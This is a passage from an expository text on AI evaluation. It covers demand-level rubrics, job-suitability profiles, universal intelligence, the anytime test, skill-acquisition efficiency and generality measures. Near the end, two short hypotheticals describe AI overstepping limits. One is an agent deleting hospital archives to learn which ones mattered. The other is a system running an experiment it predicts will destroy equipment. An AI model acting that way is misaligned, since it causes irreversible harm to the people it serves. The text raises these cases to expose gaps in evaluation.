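Success depends on both the task and the system. Prunty and colleagues compare the problem to the high jump. A coach who knows an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of past jumps is much less useful, because the bar might have been low.

Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to AI with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a task demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, doing ten easy additions without a mistake is harder than doing one, but it takes no more mathematical ability.

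Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example tasks at each level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings, or 18 for each question. Each question also has a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess.

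Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings by rating a sample of 900 cases themselves and settling their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. The five raters belonged to the team that developed the rubrics, so outsiders might have agreed less.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and fitted a curve for each model on each scale. At every level of, say, logical reasoning, they used only the questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a failure probably had something to do with logical reasoning. The curve has the same form as the item response formula introduced earlier:

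P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is again the ability and a is the slope of the curve, but the demand d comes from the rubric rather than from other test-takers' results. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 and a slope of 2. At demand 2.5, its chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. At demand 4.5, its chance is 1/(1 + e^2), or 12%. If a benchmark has nine questions at demand 2.5 for every one at 4.5, the model will score about 80%. If the proportions are reversed, it will score about 20%, even though its ability is still 3.5.

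Zhou and colleagues measured how much Meta's Llama-3.1-405B knows about natural science. It got 62% of the questions right, and its ability came out at 4.3. If they had filled the question set with copies of the hardest questions, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

Prediction also depends on the slope. With an ability of 3.5 and a slope of only 0.5, the chance of success would be 62% at demand 2.5 and 38% at 4.5, so knowing the demand would help much less. The measured curves were steep for attention and fairly flat for knowledge of social science.

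Ability estimates are less certain for the strongest models because those models often succeeded even at demand level 5. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at demand level 20 and gave it half of the total weight, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues predicted success on individual questions with a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. They trained it on the 19 ratings and each model's record of right and wrong answers, then compared it with two programs that worked from the wording of the questions. One was a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other used numerical summaries of the words.

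The table reports AUROC rather than accuracy for the predictions. AUROC is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The scores are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the models that answered more questions correctly.

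| Basis of the prediction | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but they increasingly outperformed it as the material became less familiar. The word summaries became useless on new benchmarks, probably because they had captured features specific to the old ones. The predicted probabilities were fairly close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

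This is good evidence that success on unfamiliar questions is partly predictable, but it doesn't directly test the ability profile, because the random forest used the demand ratings and the model's past answers, not the 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues also say that an important part of the predictability comes from unusualness, length and guessability, which are not abilities. In the preprint, six of the ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set. Forecasting alone may therefore not require an 18-part profile.

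The profile is more useful for explaining results. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on the scales for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires a level of 2 or less on those scales, while a hard OlymMATH question requires around 4 and sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark that requires less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. A developer could conclude that more practice at reasoning would help with the olympiad problems but perhaps do little for GPQA.

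The ratings also cast doubt on the labels that evaluators give to benchmarks. None of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined had both a good range of difficulty on the intended abilities and low demands on everything else. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its difficulty varied mainly in how much attention a model needed to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. An evaluator who used it to score calculation in a model's profile would probably mispredict how well the model would do on a short, clearly stated calculation.

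It is less clear how far the predictions extend. The questions were all in text and had definite answers, and at the last stage the researchers removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two automated graders did not clearly agree. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024 and already got 84% right, so it would be hard to distinguish the best models of 2026 on the present scales. Prediction on new benchmarks was also worse for o1 than for GPT-4o. According to the preprint, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. The rubrics may also describe difficulty less accurately for reasoning models.

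### Matching profiles to jobs

An employer would want to predict how well a system performs at work rather than on exam questions. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues took a step towards this by profiling six systems from Google and OpenAI with 19,535 test items and asking employees which abilities their work requires.

The researchers started with 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate the items. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on attention with inhibitory control or on prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both, although either could matter a great deal in a job. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because items that demanded one ability often demanded others too.

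All six systems were relatively strong in factual memory, language and social cognition, and most were weak in planning. They were also weak in object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest at planning. Performance varied more between abilities than between systems, so the profiles had similar shapes.

The estimates depend on an assumption about how abilities combine. With the settings the researchers chose, and leaving out a constant, the chance of success on an item is

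P = 1 / (1 + average of e^(−m))

where m is the system's ability minus the item's demand, and the average is over all the abilities that the item requires. Suppose an item demands level 3 on two abilities. A system at level 3 on both has a 50% chance. A system at level 6 on one and 0 on the other has margins of +3 and −3, which gives it a chance of only 9%. A serious weakness therefore costs much more than an equal strength gains.

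To check the method, the researchers simulated 20 artificial systems with known abilities and tried to recover their profiles. The shapes of the estimated profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. But the researchers used the same formula to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so this result shows only that the method works if the formula is right. They leave it to future work to test whether performance on real tasks follows the formula.

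For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose their five most important activities. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (memory for how to do things) received the most points for nearly every activity. Employees recruited through companies and people recruited online gave closely matching answers.

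The study combines the two halves into a suitability score, a weighted geometric mean of the system's abilities. In the example above, if both abilities mattered equally, the system at 6 and 0 would get the same suitability score as the system at 3 and 3, because their average levels are equal. Yet the formula for test items gives the first a 9% chance of success and the second 50%. The suitability formula has a setting that makes weaknesses count for more, and an employer should probably use it for any job where one missing ability would cause failure.

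The employees also rated how important each ability was, not what level of it the job required. Language may be very important to a receptionist's job even if the job doesn't require a high level of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to choose systems for a trial, not as a probability of success or a replacement for the trial.

### Abilities that the tests may miss

A profile can also predict badly because it leaves something out. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that this is a general problem with AI evaluation. Their title refers to brain functions that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Internet text mostly records people's conclusions, and much less often how they noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. If models learn mainly from such text, these functions will be the least reliable,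 and standard benchmarks will rarely reveal the problem.

They name six neglected areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence, social and common-sense reasoning, and abductive reasoning, which means inferring a new explanation from observations. As evidence, they collected the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when launching three models in late 2025, and had GPT-5.2 sort them into three tiers by the abilities required. Almost all fell into the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The clearest exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexibility, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support.

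The result follows partly from the method, because the top tier consists of abilities that AI researchers have "rarely explored", and such abilities are unlikely to have many popular benchmarks. Still, DeepMind independently found gaps in metacognition, learning and social cognition, so the overall result is plausible.

A small experiment shows how such a gap can make a prediction wrong. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move, and ran the request ten times per model. None could do it reliably. The models could code a working board with draggable pieces, but they often set up illegal positions. In longer sessions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code kept using the same approach despite repeated feedback, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. Someone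 who knew only that these models were excellent programmers would probably have predicted success. Later models may handle this request, as the researchers expect, but the example still shows that a model can have strong component skills and fail at a task that combines them.

Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose a worker succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour, success will fall to 50% on tasks of about three hours. For models since GPT-4, it falls to 50% at about five hours, and for people at about 25 hours. They attribute people's slower decline to abilities such as noticing and correcting one's own errors.

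That explanation may be right, but the data also allow another, because the human figure pools many people. If some were experts who nearly always succeeded and others soon got stuck, the group's success rate would decline slowly as tasks got longer, even if nobody ever corrected a mistake. Researchers would need repeated attempts by the same people to distinguish the two explanations.

Mineault and colleagues propose training models on richer evidence of human thought, such as eye movements, people's spoken descriptions of their reasoning, and brain recordings. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first step. No one yet knows whether such training would make models more predictable. More immediately, evaluators who build profiles should test self-monitoring within longer tasks, where a failure to check has consequences.

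### Whether demand scales escape the human reference

Zhou and colleagues present their scales as independent of any population. This is clearly true in one respect, since adding a new model to the study does not change the other models' scores, and researchers can score a system without recruiting a human sample. The scales also avoid the ceiling on percentiles, since a model that outperforms everyone can still move from level 6 to level 7.

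But the levels themselves are defined by reference to people. As a rule of thumb, a question belongs at level *l* if about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer it correctly, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Llama's ability of 4.3 in natural science therefore means it has an even chance of correctly answering questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. This comparison with people is less secure than DeepMind's percentiles because no sample of people took the questions. Zhou and colleagues say that future work could calibrate the levels properly.

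The choice of scales also depends on human understanding, because the researchers included only abilities that people can understand and describe in plain language. They did not assume that humans and machines have the same structure of abilities. However, if machines differ from one another in a way that people have no concept for, the scales will not measure that difference until someone finds a description for it.

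How much this matters depends on whether the same things are difficult for people and machines. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest considerable overlap, at least for questions in text. Where there is little overlap, a model will fail some low-level questions and pass some high-level ones, so its curve will be flat. An evaluator can detect the problem from the flat curve, which is an advantage over a profile that gives only a percentile.

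Prunty and colleagues also had human proportions in mind when they wrote their levels, but they don't claim that the levels match those proportions. Their calculations need only the order of the levels and the assumption that each is a fixed multiple harder than the one before. That assumption isn't based on a human sample either. In their main analysis, they set the multiple at *e*, about 2.7, without estimating it from data.

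Zhou and colleagues also want ratios on their scales to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain that doubling the demand should halve the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The log odds in their fitted curves do not follow this rule. For the model with an ability of 3.5 and a slope of 2, they are 5 at level 1, 3 at level 2 and −1 at level 4. The order of the levels is therefore easier to defend than the claim about doubling.

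The human-based definition of difficulty also stops working as systems improve. The preprint proposes a second set of rubrics that would extend the scales from level 5 to level 10 and above. By the rule of thumb, about eight people alive could answer a question at level 10, and at level 11 the expected number is below one. Beyond that point, the levels would need a definition of difficulty that does not depend on how many people could succeed.

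## Measures of intelligence without a human reference

Some researchers have tried to go further than Zhou and colleagues by measuring intelligence without reference to people, or with much less reliance on them. Their proposals include mathematical definitions that nobody can compute exactly and quantities that an evaluator could measure now.

### Objections to the human yardstick

One objection is that "human" does not identify a standard. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with them. Like Rebecca Johnson, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* which humans and tasks such comparisons refer to, but also asks how much effort they assume.

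An evaluator can partly answer this objection by stating the sample and the conditions, as DeepMind does. The choice of tasks is harder to settle. Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI is undefined until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. Even then, a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 99% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on 99.5%. Replacing 1% of the tasks with ones it always fails lowers its success rate to about 98.5%, so it no longer qualifies. This matters mainly for systems near the threshold, because replacing 1% of the tasks cannot change the success rate by more than 1 percentage point.

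Another objection is that people are not general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because programmers can now easily write software that plays far better than he does.

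Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis and Musk consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

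That answer is fair, but the chess example does not support it very well. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, yet millions have learned to play it competently. Computers play better than Carlsen, which shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but people may still be able to learn an unusually wide range of things.

Comparing machines with people also has a practical defence. Hendrycks's group and *Levels of AGI*, an earlier DeepMind framework, argue that people are the only available example of general intelligence, according to Goldfeder and colleagues. Without an agreed example, it would be hard to tell whether a new test measures general intelligence or something else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, compare existing intelligence tests to early thermometers, built before anyone knew exactly what temperature was.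 They intend this as a criticism, but early thermometers were useful, and their makers relied on familiar reference points such as freezing water. People could be a similar reference point for intelligence tests. This is a good reason to check a new test on people, but it does not follow that every machine's score should be a comparison with them.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of intelligence that does not refer to humans. It describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this idea as a formula.

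An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it has to learn from the rewards what counts as success.

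The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would qualify if its payments shrank quickly enough from round to round.
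- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For instance, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but its next number is 58. An intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong because test-takers are supposed to choose the simpler pattern.

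Imagine that there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are

A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116

B: 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.091

A leads, although B earns more in total, because the simpler environment counts four times as much.

The full measure favours breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it could exploit simple regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information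 from the senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program by seeing what it does. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A researcher who has found a 40-bit program for an environment therefore knows that the environment's complexity is at most 40 bits, but may never know whether a 35-bit program would also work. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true score but can never complete the calculation.

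In practice, an evaluator could list short programs that describe environments, test the agent in each, and weight its rewards by program length. The evaluator would have to reset the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the list's order. This would test whether the agent can solve new problems, since it would have to discover what each environment rewards. It would reveal much less about conduct. In some environments the agent can make a mistake it cannot undo, but the formula counts this only as lost reward and averages it with everything else. The formula also doesn't compare the agent's performance under pressure with its performance in ordinary conditions.

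*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula's weighting does rest on a substantial assumption, that simpler worlds are more likely. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player can repeatedly answer "yes" to receive $10 or "no" to refuse it. After twelve rounds the player has good reason to say "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. But which answer was most likely to succeed depends on which worlds are likely. An agent well suited to a world with many hidden exceptions could score low and still do well there.

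### How the reference machine changes the score

The complexity of an environment also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which researchers measure the length of programs. An environment may have a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. The difference is limited because a translation program lets one machine run the other's programs. If the translator is 10 bits long, switching machines adds at most 10 bits to any complexity. That is negligible for an object whose shortest program is a million bits long, but each bit halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, so 10 bits can reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

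In the example with two environments, another machine might assign 5 bits to the first and 3 bits to the second. Agent A would then score 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 = 0.041, and agent B would score 0.5/32 + 0.9/8 = 0.128. B's score is now about three times A's, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with an unfavourable machine the effect can be as large as the scale allows. Their proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the universal weighting. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the evaluator uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

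Leike and Hutter make AIXI fail by constructing an environment where reward depends only on the agent's first action. An agent that starts with the action AIXI would choose never gets any reward, and an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the total weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

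Whoever chooses the reference machine can also make almost any agent score highly. For any rule that a computer can follow, even "do nothing", there is a machine that gives an agent following it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule and cuts off all reward once the agent breaks it. Even AIXI, if it used this machine, would obey the rule as long as it expected some reward from doing so. It would never learn whether breaking the rule really ends all reward, because testing this would risk all its future reward.

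These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Evaluators could require that a short program translate between their machine and some standard one, but they would first have to choose the standard. Markus Müller looked for an objective choice by calculating how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

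Evaluators could still agree on a simple machine and publish the choice, just as they publish the composition of a human sample. Their scores would then be comparable, but would depend on a convention about which environments are simple. Universal intelligence therefore still needs a reference, which is a machine instead of a sample of people.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the definition into a test for any machine, person or animal. They called it an anytime test because an evaluator could stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

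In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo helped to show that researchers can calculate the difficulty of a test question without first trying it on people. His C-test asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a calculated complexity of 9, and its answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a sequence running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so its answer is g. People's C-test results correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. However, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program in 2003 that could score relatively well on many IQ tests, so success on such questions is not enough to establish general intelligence.

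The anytime test instead uses interactive environments, as universal intelligence does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that sampling environments by Legg and Hutter's weights would produce a poor test. About 16 environments with complexities of 4 bits or less would have roughly 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the more interesting ones, so a genius who was bad at very simple things would get a low score.

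They also needed a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. They add the length of an environment's program to the base-2 logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond, over a fixed number of steps, and use the program with the lowest total. For example, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 units of time to respond has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. To check whether any program has a lower total, a researcher only has to run the finite number of programs shorter than 30 bits, each up to a known time limit. The measure also excludes environments that would keep the test-taker waiting for years.

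Many environments are useless for testing because nothing the agent does affects its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test therefore requires that the agent always have at least two courses of action that lead to different rewards within a set number of steps. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the total reward cannot exceed 1, so most environments give most of it early, which favours hasty agents. An agent that acts at random also accumulates reward. The anytime test instead uses rewards from −1 to 1 and balances the environments so that random behaviour receives zero reward on average.

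The test starts with very simple environments. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that it then adjusts the complexity of the environments and the speed of the interaction to the test-taker's performance. The score depends on the complexity and speed the test-taker reaches. This avoids having to decide in advance how much the simple environments should count.

Even so, a complex environment may not be difficult. An environment might begin with ten choices between two actions and become complicated only after one of the 1,024 possible sequences. Most agents would never reach the complicated part, so the environment would be simple for them however long its program was.

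Researchers later built a prototype and gave the same exercises to people and to simple learning programs, changing only the interface. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes the design, in which the test-taker shares a space with at least two other agents, called Good and Evil, that supply the rewards. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that interfaces may differ as long as none gives away part of the solution or hides information about the task. Evaluators of current models would have to apply the same rule to the harness.

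People did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", and suggested several reasons: it did not adapt to the test-taker, its patterns were simple, it contained no noise, and it did not test social behaviour. These explanations are plausible, but the conclusion also depends on the belief that people are much more intelligent than simple learning programs, which the test was supposed to be able to establish without assuming it. Legg and Hutter had allowed for another explanation, that people are less universally intelligent than they seem. In practice, the researchers used people as the reference for judging the test, even though the test itself had no human reference.

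Like universal intelligence, the anytime test mainly measures whether a system can solve new problems. An evaluator could also run it at a fixed complexity and several speeds to see how much time pressure lowers a system's performance.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it became able to do so. Leike and Hutter point out that if later rewards count for little, an agent can get very close to the maximum score by memorising what AIXI would do in the first steps. If the agent could receive ten different signals at each step, the memorised table would need 10^20 entries for the twentieth step alone. But the table would score as high as an agent that worked out the same actions for itself.

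François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, built this distinction into his own definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. His formula can be written as

I = average over tasks T of [ω_T θ_T Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E)]

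Its terms are:

- T is a task within a chosen scope.
- ω_T is the value that the evaluator places on the task.
- θ_T is the level of skill that the system has to reach.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p_C is the probability of that curriculum.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system cannot obtain from its starting knowledge or from a program that merely fits the training examples.
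- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that is already in the system at the start.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives during training, as a share of the solution.

The shares are measured in bits of program length. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well is 1,000 bits long. A program that fits all the training examples supplies 600 of those bits, and the prior knowledge of systems X and Y supplies none of the other 400, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. System X starts with 100 relevant bits and receives 400 during training, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. System Y starts with 600 bits and receives 200, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Both reach the same level of skill, but X gets a total of 500 bits from its developers and training data, while Y gets 800.

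If the training examples already cover everything in a test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the system earns no credit for the task, however well it performs. The formula therefore differs from a percentile, which depends only on performance. A chess program that had stored good replies to millions of positions might outperform every person in a sample and still have low efficiency.

The formula has some of the same problems as universal intelligence. No general method can find the shortest programs, and their lengths depend on the reference machine. For a large language model, an evaluator would also have to work out how much of each solution the model's billions of parameters already contained after training on much of the internet. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Chollet for recommending that researchers "benchmark progress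 specifically against human intelligence". The formula contains no human score, but humans still influence which tasks he chooses and what knowledge those tasks may require.

An evaluator would therefore choose tasks that the system has not seen and that need very little prior knowledge, supply only a few examples, and measure the skill the system reaches, rather than calculate the formula. This keeps the formula's denominator small for every system without measuring it exactly. ARC-AGI, a test built on this idea, directly measures whether a system can solve new problems, but not how the system behaves when a wrong attempt would do harm.

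A system can meet a performance-based definition of AGI but not an efficiency-based one, as with the definitions from OpenAI and ARC Prize. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems qualify as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only performance-based definitions supported the claim, while those based on psychometric profiles or skill-acquisition efficiency did not. Aguilera Briones scored the systems alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

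### Adaptation speed and the artificial scientist

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which they consider more practical than checking a list of abilities because the list of possible skills never ends.

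They also expect the best systems to specialise, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on average across all possible problems. They use it to argue that a definition like Legg and Hutter's sets an impossible goal. But the theorem gives equal weight to all problems, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and under that weighting some agents are better than others. Their more convincing argument for specialisation is that any real system has limited computing power, so capacity it uses for one task may be unavailable for another.

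Goldfeder and colleagues do not provide a test procedure. An evaluator could choose a set of new tasks, set a target level of skill for each, and record how quickly the system reaches it. The result would depend on whether the evaluator measures speed in examples or hours. A system that needs 50 examples and 20 hours uses less data than one that needs 5,000 examples and one hour, but it takes longer. A hospital studying a rare disease would probably prefer the first system, while a firm with plenty of data might prefer the second.

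The evaluator would also have to control for what the system already knew. A model that had practised hundreds of similar tasks would seem to adapt quickly because it had little left to learn. Chollet's formula accounts for this through its priors term, but a measure of adaptation speed alone does not. The definition does not specify what counts as "useful", and it still refers to people, since an evaluator has to know how well people perform to tell when a system has exceeded them.

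Adaptation speed matters mainly for new problems, but it could also help show whether abilities last under pressure. For example, an evaluator could remove a tool from a system that was working well and measure how long the system took to recover its earlier performance. Fast adaptation does not guarantee good conduct, however. The agent clearing space on the hospital's servers might quickly learn which archives mattered by deleting them and seeing which deletions led to complaints.

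Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation. In a 2025 overview of AGI research, he describes AGI as an artificial scientist and identifies data efficiency and energy efficiency as the main bottlenecks. Being a scientist requires more than adapting quickly, because a scientist has to decide what to find out as well as learn from the results.

An evaluator could test for an artificial scientist by putting the system in a simulated world with invented physical laws. The system would design and run up to 100 experiments, then predict the outcomes of new ones. The evaluator could score the accuracy of its predictions against the number of experiments and the energy it used, without testing any people. This would be a demanding test of whether the system can solve new problems. If some experiments could permanently destroy the equipment, the test would also provide some evidence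 about how the system acts when the stakes are high.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A system might correctly predict that an experiment would destroy the equipment and run it anyway. An evaluator who scored only the predictions would miss this failure.

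### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. Evaluators can use this definition without assuming that a single hidden ability explains the results, and they can change benchmarks over time.

They recognise that an average is not enough. One model might succeed on all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while another succeeds on half the tasks at every level of difficulty. Both could have the same average, but the first is much more predictable. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot a model's success rate ψ against difficulty h, and calculate

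S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the model succeeds. S measures how widely the model's successes are spread over the range of difficulty. They adapted the idea from work by Hernández-Orallo and others, and they use 1/S as a direct measure of generality.

This formula works for the comparison above but gives strange results for other comparisons. A model that succeeds on everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond it has S² = 2/3, which gives a generality of 1.22. A model that succeeds on everything up to difficulty 4 has S² = 16/3, which gives 0.43. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its generality is about a third as high. A model that succeeds on half the tasks at every level up to 4 gets 0.61, which is higher than the score of the model that succeeds on all of them.

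A better measure would be the spread of the difficulties at which a model stops succeeding. The first two models each have a single clear limit, so both would have a spread of zero. The third fails half the tasks from the start and the other half from difficulty 4, so the standard deviation of its limits would be 2. An evaluator would report this spread alongside the model's level of ability, since a model that reliably solved only trivial tasks would also have a spread of zero.

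An evaluator using this approach would draw tasks at random from a defined domain, estimate their difficulty, and plot success rates against difficulty. The evaluator could measure difficulty by the computation a task requires or by the time people need, but the second measure would reintroduce a human reference. The number of tasks matters more than the number of questions in each. If a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a random sample of 25 tasks leaves a standard error of about 4 points in the average success rate, even with thousands of questions per task. Halving that error would take 100 tasks.

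The proposal measures breadth well, but a model could get an excellent score using methods it already had. To test how the model handles unfamiliar problems, an evaluator would have to use tasks its developers could not have prepared it for.

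## Tests on problems the system has not seen

A problem can be new to a system in different ways. It may be a new item of a familiar kind, which a known method will solve. It may follow a new rule, so the system has to work out its own method. Or the whole kind of problem may be new, including the format, the controls and the goal.

Evaluators can make sure test items are new to a system by keeping the questions private. To test it on new rules, they also have to make the private problems unlike the published ones. New kinds of problem are the hardest to keep new, because developers can start preparing for a format as soon as they see one example of it.

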